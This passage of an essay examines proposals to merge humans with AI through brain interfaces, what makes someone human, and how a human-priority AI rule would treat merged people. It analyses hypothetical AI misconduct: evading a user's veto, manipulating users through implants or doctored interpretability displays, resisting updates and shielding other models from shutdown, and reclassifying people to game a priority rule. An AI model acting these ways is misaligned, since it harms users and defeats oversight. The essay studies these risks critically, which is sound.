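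Musk seems to accept much of this. In a 2019 podcast interview quoted on Musk Wiki, a site that collects his statements, he predicted that "the vast majority of our intelligence will be digital". He said that people wouldn't feel smarter than a digital supercomputer and so should join it.

If nearly all the thinking is digital, Mara's biological part could still provide the goals, and she could take legal responsibility for the results. Some customers may also prefer to deal with a person. But none of these contributions makes her faster than an AI working alone. They protect her place only if laws or customers insist on human involvement, and a rule requiring human approval would protect an unmerged person just as well.

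Merged people could still have an advantage for a while in work where AI remains weak. niplav also grants that a human with an interface would be more capable than a human without one. That might decide who gets a job, but it doesn't mean humans could compete with the most capable machines.

### Would the AI be on your side?

In a 2017 essay that niplav quotes, the writer Tim Urban explained Musk's idea using the limbic system, a set of brain regions involved in drives and emotions. When you need food, you say that you are hungry, not that your limbic system is. Urban expected a merged AI to feel like part of you in the same way, so that disagreeing with it would feel like arguing with yourself.

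Mara's feeling of ownership doesn't show who is making her decisions or that she is safe. As niplav points out, a dangerous AI is dangerous because it is a more intelligent planner with goals of its own, and the limbic system isn't that kind of planner compared with the rest of the brain.

Suppose the goals of Mara's AI conflict with hers. It will probably achieve its goals more fully if she can't interfere, so it has a reason to get round her veto, and being connected to her gives it more ways to do so. AI safety researchers call this kind of motive instrumental, because the AI doesn't need to dislike Mara to have it. If the AI's goals already match hers, it was already safe before the surgeons connected it. On this argument, merging is a good idea only if the AI already shares your interests, because merging doesn't make it share them.

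This is persuasive for an AI that pursues a goal as far as it can, which is the kind niplav has in mind. niplav accepts that merging might help with a different kind of AI, though nobody had worked out exactly what such an AI would be. AI systems may also turn out to be imperfectly aligned, neither hostile nor completely trustworthy. A person who noticed such a system's small mistakes early could correct them before they grew. Merging might then make an AI safer, but only by improving supervision, so it would have the limits described above.

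Altman's argument about two species has a different weakness. Humans are one species and have fought each other throughout history, so turning two groups into one doesn't by itself make the members care about each other. A merger also wouldn't remove the AI systems that hadn't merged with anyone, so the conflict he feared could continue between them and merged people.

His own examples also count against him, since they describe systems that had become closely involved in his life while serving somebody else's purposes. He thought the merger had already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he had become extremely addicted to the internet and found it very hard to resist the algorithms.

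### Who else could use the connection?

A device that can write to the brain gives the AI a more direct way to influence a person. People have some defences against manipulation through speech because they have always had to deal with it. niplav thinks the brain has no such defences against an adversary that sends signals straight to the neurons. Limiting the AI to a few bits and a few brain regions might not be enough, because the regions aren't sealed off from one another.

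Jiang's doubts about uploading skills apply less to steering someone's choices, which probably requires much less precision. A pattern of brain activity copied from one pianist would have to suit another person's hands, muscles, senses and ways of correcting mistakes, so nobody is likely to install piano playing in an afternoon. But a device could influence Mara's choices without putting any belief into her head, by making her feel slightly more at ease whenever she considered one option and slightly uneasy about the other. Today's stimulation is too crude to do this reliably, but it looks like an easier goal for engineers than uploading a skill.

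The company that runs the software could do this too, for profit, and so could a hacker who broke in. niplav also mentions a 2020 essay that examines brain interfaces as a possible cause of permanent, worldwide totalitarian rule. A government wouldn't need to write anything to people's brains if it could read them to find out who disagreed with it.

One answer is to build devices that only read brain activity, which would rule out the direct attack. But the AI would learn about human psychology faster and could still influence the person through a screen. niplav imagines an AI whose user inspects its inner workings with special software. An AI that understood both the software and the user could alter itself so that the display showed something manipulative, such as apparent signs that it was suffering, whether or not the user had an implant.

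Designers could add other protections, such as an off switch or a separate circuit that limits stimulation and that the AI can't reprogram. These seem sensible for any device that writes to the brain, but each narrows the connection, and the case for merging depends on a wide one. A read-only device with strict limits might be reasonably safe, but it would be more like a very good keyboard than a merger with AI.

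### Would merging spread power?

Musk told Axios that he wanted a "democratization of intelligence", so that governments and large corporations would not monopolize it in purely digital form. Millions of people with strong AI systems of their own might together counterbalance a government or company that had the strongest one, even if no single person could match it.

Torres, a critic of the tech industry's plans for humanity's future, asks who would own the computers and who would get to merge. Torres predicts that the billionaires who own the technology will never let everyone else join them. Most of this criticism is about mind uploading, where a person would depend completely on whoever owned the machines.

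The prediction of exclusion seems too strong. Companies that sell phones and chatbots try to reach as many people as possible, and according to Pulse 2.0's *Merge Labs*, Merge Labs has promised to make its technology accessible. Ownership is a harder question, because people can have access to a service without having power over it. The company that runs the AI decides what the model does, what it costs and when it changes. Musk controls both Neuralink and an AI company, and OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs. If a million people let one company's model propose 95 of their 100 daily decisions, as Mara does, merging would concentrate power by giving that company a great deal of influence.

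Implant users are also vulnerable when the company that makes their device fails. Zheng and Meister note that the major companies making electrode implants for blind people went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. The epilepsy patient who grieved for her warning device lost it for a similar reason.

A better version of Musk's proposal would let people own their AI systems, inspect them, and change suppliers without another operation, which might spread power. But people could do all of this with AI on an ordinary computer, where changing suppliers is much easier. The connection to the brain would have to add enough ability to make up for the extra dependence on a supplier.

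Torres also thinks that uploaded people would be so different from us that we would classify them as a new species. If AI systems were built to put humans first, merged people who changed that much might lose the protection they hoped to gain.

### Decades against months

A merger can protect people only if it is ready in time. Merge Labs is working on a timescale of decades. Altman wrote in 2017 that most guesses put a merger between 2025 and 2075. Musk told Axios that his interface was "probably on the order of a decade" away. Eight years later, only about a hundred people have an implanted interface, counting all makers.

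If the number of implant users doubled every year, it would still take about 20 years to reach 80 million people, or 1% of the world's population. Those people would also need an implant that does much more than move a cursor.

AI has been improving much faster. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at about one hour for a leading model from early 2025. For a model METR evaluated in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, the longest METR thinks its current tasks can reliably measure. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles about every four months.

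These measurements mostly cover software and similar computer work, so they don't show that AI is improving equally fast at everything. It would also be a mistake to assume that the doubling time will stay at four months for 20 years. But even if it stretched to two years, AI systems could handle tasks about a thousand times longer after 20 years than they can now.

AI progress might slow down a lot, or governments might restrain it, which would give interface makers time to catch up but also make merging less urgent. Advanced AI might also help invent much better interfaces, but people would then have to get through the arrival of very capable AI without merging, and trust such an AI to design a device for their heads. Musk Wiki quotes Musk as saying that Neuralink should solve the problem "sooner rather than later" because digital superintelligence is coming. On current figures, Neuralink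 is more likely to solve it after superintelligence arrives than before.

### Smaller jobs for brain interfaces

Interfaces could still contribute to safety without a full merger. niplav discusses several ways they might raise human intelligence, such as by letting people look up facts during a conversation, hold about 11 items in mind instead of about seven, or send someone a complicated idea without explaining it. People with such abilities might solve AI safety problems that no one has solved so far. If biological humans became intelligent enough, they might not need to build superintelligent machines.

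The same devices would help people trying to make AI more powerful. niplav therefore expects no net benefit from widespread interfaces that increase intelligence but not wisdom. Safety would gain an advantage only if the best devices went solely to people working on it, which is the opposite of spreading them widely to prevent a monopoly. The few people who became vastly more intelligent might also become "drunk with power".

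Interfaces could also help researchers with alignment. An AI could show a person possible outcomes and learn from the brain's response which ones the person prefers. A researcher might follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice when it starts to hide something. Engineers could have a connected human do an AI's long-term planning, the part most likely to go wrong, and leave the short-term planning to the machine.

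Jiang's distinction also applies to learning values from brain signals, the method that sounds most direct. A device might detect that Mara likes the idea of a large bonus before she has remembered that a colleague earned it. If the AI learned from her first reaction, it would learn something she doesn't endorse. Asking her to confirm each judgement would solve this, but it would bring back the slow human pace that the interface was meant to overcome. niplav argues more generally that a person at a keyboard can do nearly everything in such research that a person with an interface can, only more slowly.

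Before writing the review, niplav was quite sceptical that interfaces would help with alignment. Afterwards, niplav valued research on them at about 1.5 times the earlier estimate, but still thought other work, such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI systems, had a much higher expected value. niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, and the 1.5 figure is a guess, but the arguments don't depend on either.

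### Making an AI count you as part of itself

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has proposed a way to give people and AI shared interests without an implant. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in personal identity comes in degrees. An AI that followed Hendrycks's theory would care about other beings according to how much of its own identity they carry. It would try to maximize S = Σ c × w, a sum over every being, including itself, where *w* is how well the being's life is going and *c*, between 0 and 1, is how connected the being is to the AI.

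Hendrycks calculates connectedness by dividing the AI's identity into pieces of information, such as memories, skills and traits. In the simplest version, everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, so a memory that only two beings share counts for a lot and something that millions of systems know counts for almost nothing.

Suppose Mara's AI has an identity made of 100 units of information. Of these, 50 are general knowledge that a million other systems also have, 30 are memories it shares only with Mara, and 20 belong to the AI alone. Mara's connectedness is 30 ÷ 2 ÷ 100, or 0.15. The AI's connectedness to itself is 0.20 + 0.15, or 0.35. If an action would improve Mara's life by 10 and make the AI's existence worse by 4, the gain weighted by connectedness is 1.5 and the loss is 1.4, so the AI helps her.

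If the company stores the shared memories in nine other AI systems, eleven beings carry them, so Mara's connectedness falls to about 0.03 and the AI's to about 0.23. The same action now brings the AI a gain of about 0.3 and a loss of about 0.9, so the AI no longer helps Mara, even though neither she nor her relationship with the AI has changed. Hendrycks says the shared history has to be "non-redundant", but digital memories are easy to copy, and companies have good reasons to make backups.

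The theory also gives the AI little reason to care about strangers. Most people would share only common knowledge with it, and common knowledge hardly counts. An AI devoted to Mara might seriously harm a stranger for her sake. People who couldn't afford such a companion, or didn't want one, would get little protection.

Hendrycks thinks control alone won't be enough, because an AI that merely obeys has no deep reason to stay loyal once it can escape. He also argues that an AI of this kind would be less afraid of being shut down, since much of it would continue in other systems and people. But it would strongly resist an update that erased its distinctive memories or changed its character. Its developers would need to make those changes if it had developed a harmful character.

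Someone would also have to build an AI that cares in this way. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AI systems will tend to do so naturally, and cites research suggesting that current systems favour others like themselves and act to protect similar models from being shut down. This is some evidence that an AI's concern can extend beyond itself, but so far only to other AI systems. If concern for people doesn't arise naturally, engineers would have to train it into the AI, which would require solving part of the alignment problem.

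## Is a person with an artificial brain still human?

People have rarely needed an exact definition of "human" because, apart from disputes about embryos or extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, everyone can tell who is human. Mara would be harder to classify, and so would the version of her who keeps all her neurons but shares her thinking with a powerful AI system.

### Human, person and mattering morally

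People can easily confuse being human with being a person or having moral status. Many philosophers use "person" to mean a being with certain mental abilities, such as reasoning and self-awareness. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Ordinary adults have all three properties, so we seldom need to say which one we mean.

Even without artificial brains, being a human animal and being a person don't go together in some cases. Olson points out that a patient in a persistent vegetative state, who has permanently lost all mental capacities, is certainly a human animal, but we might not want to call the patient a person. He says the same of human embryos. He also sees nothing in the idea of a person that rules out people who aren't organic at all, such as the God of traditional theism.

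Moral status is harder to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes a commonsense view that infants and people with cognitive impairments have full moral status and most animals don't. It finds that no existing theory fully accounts for this difference. *Animus*, an article about animals that carry human brain tissue, holds that what a brain does matters morally, not its origin or material, and that consciousness is enough for at least some moral status. If that is right and Mara is still conscious after ten years, she has not lost her moral status by losing her neurons, whether or not she is still human.

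### Five criteria

We may rely on any of five criteria when we call someone human. The table applies them to Mara at the three stages of her operation, and to the version of her with an AI system and a living brain.

| What makes someone human | 1% replaced | 50% replaced | 100% replaced | Living brain joined to a powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being a living organism of the species | Human | Human | Disputed | Human |
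| Having human cells or a human genome | Human | Human | Human, except in the brain | Human |
| Having begun life as a human | Human | Human | Human, if she is the same individual | Human |
| Having typical human abilities and emotions | Human | Human, if she still has feelings | Human, if she still has feelings | Doubtful |
| Being recognised as human by others | Human | Probably human | Uncertain, if people know | Uncertain, if people know |

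### A living human organism

In biology, a human is a living member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Connecting an AI system to Mara's brain doesn't change whether she is one, because her body still breathes, digests and heals. Replacing her neurons might change it. Francescotti (2021) explains that if we are animals, and animals must stay "sufficiently organic", we could not survive a gradual replacement of our organic parts with inorganic ones, though it is tempting to think we could. This criterion is vague because nothing settles how much organic material is sufficient.

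Pruss (2007), in *Animalism and Brains*, argues that no prosthesis is part of an animal. He defines a prosthesis as a device that does a body part's work but that the body doesn't maintain or nourish. If a roomful of machinery replaced a patient's heart, we wouldn't think the patient had grown to fill the room. If a motor failed and a doctor turned the shaft by hand, the doctor wouldn't become part of the patient either. Pruss sees no reason to treat a small machine inside the chest differently. He adds that someone else can own your artificial leg, or lease it to you, but nobody else can own a part of your body.

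If Pruss is right, Mara's devices never become part of her, and after ten years she is at best a human animal without a brain. His point about ownership is weak because it relies on what the law now allows. A legislature could forbid creditors to repossess the devices Mara thinks with. His example of the doctor at the shaft is harder to answer. One could say the doctor is a separate animal, but Pruss replies that a robotic guide dog wouldn't be part of its owner either. Still, a guide dog gives its owner a few cues, while each of Mara's devices exchanges signals with thousands of cells and other devices. Weber's view that a new part comes to belong by working with the old ones fits her devices much better than it fits the dog.

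Mara's body might also remain a human animal without a brain. Olson used to hold that a human life requires a working brainstem. In *The Role of the Brainstem in Personal Identity* he says the neurologist Alan Shewmon appears to have refuted this. Shewmon collected cases of patients whose bodies kept working on a ventilator after their brains had died. If a human animal can live with no working brainstem, Mara's body can presumably live with an artificial one.

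Tomas, the opposite case, has a living brain in an artificial body. Pruss imagines surgeons removing a patient's body below the neck while machines supply blood to the head. The patient loses touch, taste and smell, and then microphones and cameras replace the ears and eyes. Only a brain and prostheses are left, and the patient could have been conscious throughout. Pruss concludes that a human animal could survive all of this. He is less confident about replacement that continues into the brain, and grants that the patient might then fade out of existence. On his view, Tomas is a human animal with a very small body, while Mara's case is doubtful, though anyone who met them both would probably guess the opposite.

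### A patient who talks after brain death

In many countries, doctors can declare a patient dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working, even if a ventilator keeps the heart beating. After ten years Mara has no neurons left, so this criterion, read literally, implies that she is dead. But when doctors test for brain death, they check whether the patient responds, whether the pupils react to light and whether the patient can breathe unaided. Mara would show all three signs of life, so doctors would not declare her dead.

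The literal reading also gives no believable time of death. The criterion requires the loss of all brain function, so Mara is still alive when 99.9% of her neurons are gone. She then has 86 million left, and the operation has less than four days to go. One second before the end, she has 272. Somewhere in between, too few neurons remain to perform any brain function, so she might meet the criterion for death while she is still talking. If she had registered as an organ donor, surgeons could then in principle take her heart.

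Doctors can also declare death when circulation stops for good, but a patient with an artificial heart isn't dead, because the blood still circulates. Speer (2026), in *The repaired man or the man with extras*, mentions an artificial heart that people can use while going to school. We could read the brain criterion the same way, as a rule about what a brain does, in which case Mara would be alive.

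Some defenders of the brain criterion would reject this reading. Tollefsen (2016), in *Brain Death and Irreplaceable Parts*, argues that a human being can't survive the loss of an irreplaceable part, meaning one that the animal can't live without and that has no possible substitute. He thinks the brain is such a part but the heart is not, because a patient can receive a heart transplant. He thinks a transplanted hand can become part of the patient, because the body takes its living tissue into its own life, but a plastic and metal hand can't. He also cites Melissa Moschella's argument that an organism must direct itself, so a substitute for the brain, which coordinates all the other organs, would in some sense direct it from outside.

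If this argument is right, Mara's body is no longer the human being it used to be, however active it is. But her devices sit where her neurons sat and respond to her body as her neurons did. They direct her from outside only if they are not parts of her, which is the point in dispute. Tollefsen was also writing about bodies whose brains have been destroyed, with no substitute that enables them to talk.

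### Human cells, and the trouble with percentages

An adult body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells, and its 86 billion neurons make up about 0.3% of them. After all her neurons have been replaced, nearly all of Mara is still living tissue with her own genome. Tomas has lost more than 99% of his cells. If we only count cells, Mara is far more human than Tomas.

But having human cells can't be enough to make something human, because a kidney waiting for a transplant has them too. Perhaps brain cells should count for more than other cells. *Animus* discusses an experiment in which scientists implanted organoids, small lab-grown clumps of human brain tissue, in rats. The rats did no better than other rats on learning tests. "They are rats, and they stay rats," the neurobiologist Giorgia Quadrato, who was not involved, told The New York Times. If human neurons don't make a rat human because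 they don't change what the rat can do, it is unclear why replacing Mara's neurons with devices that do the same work would make her less human. The clumps were small compared with a whole brain, however, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A simple rule might be that someone is human as long as at least half of their neurons are alive. Under this rule, Mara would stop being human after five years. If the threshold were 49%, she would remain human for another five weeks. Nothing anyone could observe about her would favour one threshold over the other.

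A percentage also doesn't reflect what the neurons do. The 2009 study behind the figure of 86 billion found about 80% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Only about 19% were in the cerebral cortex, which is heavily involved in seeing, speaking and planning. Under the rule, a patient whose whole cerebellum was replaced would stop being human, while one whose entire cortex was replaced would easily qualify.

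Healthy people's brains vary a great deal too. *Response to the ISSCR guidelines on human–animal chimera research* cites a 44-year-old civil servant whose brain had formed as a thin layer around a large chamber of fluid. Its volume was reduced by more than 50% to 75%, but his neurological development was otherwise normal. He may still have had enough neurons to meet a threshold based on cell count, since tissue can be compressed without losing cells. But he would have failed a rule requiring a minimum brain size, even though nobody would doubt that he was human.

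Pruss faces the same difficulty when he asks how much of an animal can be replaced with prostheses before it is "too much". Weight fails as a measure because an animal with enormous limbs could survive their replacement. Counting organs or cells fails for the same reason. He also considers how quickly the animal would die without the part. By that measure, blood vessels matter as much as anything, yet an animal could probably live with artificial ones. He prefers functional complexity, which we can roughly judge by how complicated a substitute would have to be. This explains why the brain matters more than the legs, but it doesn't establish what percentage of neurons would be too much to replace.

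Laws often need arbitrary lines, so the fact that some people are mature at 17 is a weak objection to a voting age of 18. But maturity tends to increase with age, while nothing measurable about Mara's mind changes with the percentage of her brain that is artificial. A lawmaker could still choose a cutoff for convenience, but could not defend it as an estimate of anything known about her.

### Having begun life as a human

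By this criterion Mara is human at every stage, and so is the version of her with the AI system, because she was born to human parents. The criterion agrees with a common idea in biology that a species is a line of descent, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

Mara meets the criterion only if she is the same individual as the baby her parents brought home. If the original Mara ceased to exist around year six, the woman with the devices was never born, so she isn't human by this criterion. A computer copy made from a scan has the same problem. The point at which a human life begins is also vague, although this doesn't affect Mara.

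A more serious difficulty is that, on this view, nobody could stop being human without ceasing to exist. Suppose Mara's AI system grew until it did nearly all of her thinking, and she no longer cared about anything she used to care about. If she was still the same individual, she would be as human as ever. Descent also can't be all that makes someone human, because if everyone human needed human parents, there could have been no first humans.

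### Typical human abilities and emotions

Mara keeps all her abilities. She also has emotions if that only means reacting and talking as people do, but whether she feels them depends on whether her devices support consciousness. Newborn babies can't yet reason or speak, so the criterion needs qualifying. We could count someone as human if they belong to a kind that normally develops these abilities, but that brings back the question of what kind Mara belongs to.

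With an AI system, the same person may fail the criterion because she can do too much. Speer proposes a similar line between patients and cyborgs. He notes that "human cyborg" has no accepted definition, and asks how many devices it would take to make one, or whether AI has to take part in the decisions. In his view, people with implants are "repaired", however many devices they have, as long as their abilities don't exceed those of healthy people. Someone with an artificial organ who can do more than a healthy person is a cyborg. By this standard, Mara would be a cyborg if she had a living brain and a powerful AI system, but not if she merely had no neurons.

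Other definitions give the opposite result. *Pioneering neurohackers* reports interviews with 13 people who experiment with technology on their own nervous systems. Eight defined a cyborg as someone with synthetic or inorganic technology inside the body. By that definition, Mara would become a cyborg when her surgeons implanted the first device. Three thought that glasses, wearables or smartphones were enough, which would make most adults cyborgs.

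It isn't obvious that a cyborg is no longer human, but Demetriades and colleagues, cited in the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, argue that being more robotic makes someone less human. Other authors in the review reply that people have always relied on tools and have long replaced broken parts of their bodies. *Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)* raises the possibility that the brain could become completely artificial, and the question of how we would then classify the person.

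"More robotic" can mean having more artificial parts or behaving more like a machine. Mara has billions of artificial parts but behaves as she always did. An AI system might make her decisions quicker and colder without replacing any of her cells, and the worry about losing what makes us human seems to apply better to that change. But behaving like a machine is also a vague criterion, since nobody can specify how calm or how good at mathematics a person may become before they stop being human.

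### Being recognised by others

*Cyborgs and moral identity* (Gillett, 2006) considers whether someone whose brain relies on intelligent technology is a machine or a person, and ties the answer to personal and social skills. Mara's colleagues and family deal with her every day and will probably go on treating her as human. But if their treatment makes her human, she could be human at work, where nobody knows about the devices, and not at a hospital that has her records. People have also often wrongly refused to see members of other groups as fully human. Recognition by others is therefore a poor definition of being human, but it will affect how they treat Mara.

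Psychologists study a related reaction, dehumanisation, in which people deny that others have human qualities. *The metadehumanization induction task* (Fontesse, Laniepce and Maurage, 2026) describes a mechanistic form, in which people deny others qualities such as warmth.

In *Human or Robot*, Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary (2019) tested whether people dehumanise those who use products to improve their minds. In their first study, participants dehumanised consumers who used the products to exceed normal mental abilities, denying them emotional ability and likening them to robots. They did not dehumanise consumers who used the same products to restore lost abilities. Castelo and his colleagues think this dehumanisation is a key reason people are reluctant to use such products themselves.

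The products were the same, so people did not seem like robots just because they had one. This suggests that a stroke patient whose AI system restored her speech would not seem like a robot, while a healthy lawyer with the same system might. Mara fits neither group, because she had lost nothing before getting her devices and gains nothing from them. Likening someone to a robot is also weaker than believing that they are not human, since people can say it of a dull colleague without doubting that the colleague is human.

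*Served by a cyborg*, by Hess, Mende and colleagues, reports three more recent studies of how customers respond to employees whose technology raises their abilities beyond natural limits. The studies examined whether customers saw these workers as more than human as well as less than human, and how warm and competent they seemed. Customers responded differently to them than to ordinary employees. So a person who merges with AI may attract admiration and distaste at once, which a single scale of "humanness" would miss.

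The closest experiment to Mara's case is about robots. In one study from *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 201 people looked at a picture of a woman. About half read that she was human. The others read that she represented a robot of the near future that would look and move exactly like a human and pass as one in long conversations. Everyone then rated whether she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The study tested whether people would deny these qualities to the robot just because it was not biological, and the paper concludes that they do. With about 100 people in each group, the study could detect a moderate difference but could have missed a small one.

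Strangers might react the same way to a description of Mara at 100% replacement. But unlike the robot in the study, Mara was once a child, and people might give her the benefit of the doubt because of her past. They might do so more readily at 50% replacement than at 100%, but nobody has tested this.

Contact with AI may also affect how people see humans who have no devices. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that after people see an AI system as somewhat human, they tend to rate actual people as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the system had abilities that no human could have, or was impressive only at thinking. In those cases people seem to have set it apart from humans. That would be harder with a merged person, because the AI and the human would share one voice.

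## Would an AI that puts humans first protect merged people?

People can live and work with Mara for years without deciding whether she is human. An AI system that gives human interests extra weight will eventually have to answer that question to decide how much of a resource to give her.

### Why anyone would want the rule

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if people lived alongside digital minds (minds that run on computers) that mattered morally at least as much as people do. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe nine ways a digital mind could become one. Some are controversial, such as having preferences of superhuman strength. Others follow from ordinary facts about computers. An owner can copy a digital mind as fast as the hardware allows,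 so a handful could become a huge majority within a fraction of a human lifetime. A mind on fast enough hardware could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

Digital minds would probably also need fewer resources to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The choice would then be between one month of human life and 120 months of digital life. An AI that counted every month equally would let the human die, and so would one that gave human months ten times the weight, since the digital minds would still be ahead by 12 to 1.

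They see the same problem in familiar policies. If a government paid every mind the same basic income, a growing digital population would push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If it aimed to do equal good with each payment, it would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's. And if every mind had a vote, the digital majority would control taxes, benefits and property law.

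On a simple utilitarian view, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, humans should then hand over everything they have and die out once they are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom instead prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By utilitarian standards, this is almost as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world much richer. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) also suggests larger minimums, up to about 10% of all accessible resources for the humans who already exist.

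Such a bargain is hard to keep when one side is far more numerous and capable. One approach is to build digital minds that want to uphold it, which amounts to building a human-priority rule into them. Shulman and Bostrom worry that it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences so that they consent to an arrangement, as many people think it would be wrong to do this to a child. But programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

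People who merge with AI could end up on either side of this divide. Shulman and Bostrom note that enhanced or uploaded humans might share at least some of the benefits open to digital minds, such as lives without pain or disease, and they add in a later paper that uploaded humans could think orders of magnitude faster. Mara's devices give her none of these advantages, because they only copy what her neurons did. But a woman with a powerful AI system in her head might use far more computing power than her neighbours and benefit far more from it. Anyone applying the rule would then have to decide whether to protect her from super-beneficiaries or protect her neighbours from her.

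### Two principles that count against the rule

Shulman and Bostrom test proposals against two principles. Both concern beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience.

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if the beings differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if they differ only in how they came into existence, they have the same moral status.

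If Mara's devices preserve her experience, then under the substrate principle she has the same moral status ten years after signing the consent form as on the day she signed it. An AI that lowered her weight from 10 to 1 over that time because of the devices would violate the principle. The ontogeny principle rules out arguing that she still matters more than a digital mind because she was born to human parents. Under that principle, an exact duplicate of her that engineers built from scratch would matter as much as she does.

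The principles apply only if the conscious experience is the same, so someone who thinks Mara's experience has faded can accept both principles and still deny her equal status. They also do little to protect the version of Mara with an AI system, because her mind no longer works as it did.

Two beings can have the same moral status without being entitled to the same treatment. Bostrom and Shulman give the example of parents, who may put their own children first while accepting that other children matter just as much. Promises can also justify unequal treatment, and a state might limit the votes of illegally mass-produced copies. So a human-priority rule conflicts with the principles if it rests on the idea that humans matter more in themselves, but not necessarily if it rests on a promise or a relationship.

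### A hundred humans and nine hundred digital minds

To illustrate the boundary problem, suppose a society of 100 humans and 900 digital minds has 1,900 units of resources. A human body needs 5 units to stay alive, and a digital mind needs half a unit. An equal split gives each of them 1.9 units, so the humans die.

So the society builds an AI that gives each human a weight of 10 and each digital mind a weight of 1, and divides the resources in proportion. The weights add up to 1,900, so each human gets 10 units and each digital mind gets 1. Then 50 of the humans merge with AI. Their bodies are still biological and need 5 units each.

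| What happens | Unmerged human | Merged person | Digital mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody merges | 10 | – | 1 |
| 50 merge and still count as human | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 merge and no longer count as human | 13.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anything with one human neuron counts, and every digital mind acquires one | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If the AI draws the boundary narrowly and excludes the 50, the weights add up to only 1,450, and each merged person gets 1.3 units, which is not enough to live on. Musk and Altman recommended merging so that people would not be left behind by machines, but here merged people are counted with the machines even though they need more than machines do. Their new abilities could earn them the missing 8.7 units, but people who could do that would hardly need the rule, and merged people would probably remain slower than AI systems that work alone.

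The penalty also grows as more people merge. The first person to merge falls from 10 units to about 1. The last unmerged human receives 18.8 units and would fall to 1.9 by merging.

Everyone else gains from the exclusion. The unmerged humans get 3.1 units more each and the digital minds get 0.3 more, so if everyone voted out of self-interest, the exclusion would pass by 950 votes to 50. The digital minds would vote differently under a compromise like Shulman and Bostrom's, where humans as a group own a fixed share. If that share were 1,000 units, excluding the 50 would give each remaining human 20 units, but 950 minds instead of 900 would share the other 900 units, so each digital mind would get slightly less.

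A wide boundary fails in another way. Human neurons are not hard to get, since laboratories already grow them and scientists have put clumps of them into rats. The first digital mind to acquire one would go from 1 unit to almost 10. The others would then have the same reason to acquire one, and once they all had, the rule would no longer favour anyone and the humans would starve.

Requiring more neurons would make it harder to qualify, but it could still lead to both errors at once. After ten years Mara has no living neurons, so any minimum would exclude her, while a data centre connected to a large enough vat of human brain tissue would qualify.

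### What the AI would have reason to do

Besides applying someone else's definition of who counts as human, a capable AI could affect how many people meet it.

If the AI's rule is to meet human needs before using resources for anything else, each person who merges and stops counting as human frees the 5 units her body needs. An AI with other uses for those units has a reason to encourage mergers, for example by making the surgery cheap and pleasant. It wouldn't need to lie about the implants as long as nobody asked how they would affect the patient's legal standing.

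An AI with the goal of preserving humans might instead try to stop people from merging with AI. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who have to serve ants, to explore how superintelligent AI might serve us. In one of his stories, the humans spread across the galaxy to keep the ants safe. They treat the ant hill as sacred, so they won't alter one or move any ants into space, even though the ants might have liked to spread to other planets. An AI with a similarly fixed idea of a human being might refuse to let Mara have her operation, or regard her surgeons as killers. Conitzer doesn't draw this conclusion himself, because his "no cyborgs and no biohacking assumption" sets aside the possibility that people might merge with AI.

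The easiest course for the AI would be to reclassify people. In another of Conitzer's stories, humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters farm them, release them beside the ant colonies and spear them. This satisfies the goal the humans were given but leaves the ants worse off. Similarly, an AI that had to provide for every human could count fewer people as human. It might start with Mara and go on to patients with brain stimulators, without needing their consent.

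Reclassification could also benefit an AI. The AI in Mara's head proposes 95 of every 100 decisions she makes. If the two count together as one human, its goals may also get the tenfold weight, so an AI that wanted more influence would have a reason to look for a willing host.

These dangers come from an AI that follows the wording of its rule without caring why people wanted it. An AI that did care would presumably ask Mara's neighbours whether they had meant to abandon her. Since nobody can be sure which kind they have built, it would be safer to let courts or a public register decide who counts as human, and to give the AI no say.

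### Do the reasons for priority still apply to Mara?

Whether the boundary should include Mara depends on why humans get priority in the first place.

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defended **loyalty to the species** as a reason to put humans first. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains that Williams didn't think humans were important from the point of view of the universe, because he didn't think the universe had one. Williams thought humans matter more to us, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He imagined wiser and better aliens who decide that the world would improve without our prejudices, or without us. People who resisted them would be showing loyalty to their species, much like members of an ethnic or cultural group who resist assimilation. Williams knew that such loyalties have often led to lies and violence, but he thought this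 one was respectable.

Julian Savulescu, who criticises Williams, asks us to imagine discovering that half of the human population is made of silicon. He thinks we probably wouldn't be very bothered, and concludes that species membership doesn't matter to us. Grau replies that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species doesn't matter to us. In Grau's view, Williams relied on the everyday idea of a kind of being to which we belong, and our silicon neighbours would obviously belong to that kind too. If Grau is right, Mara also belongs to it after ten years.

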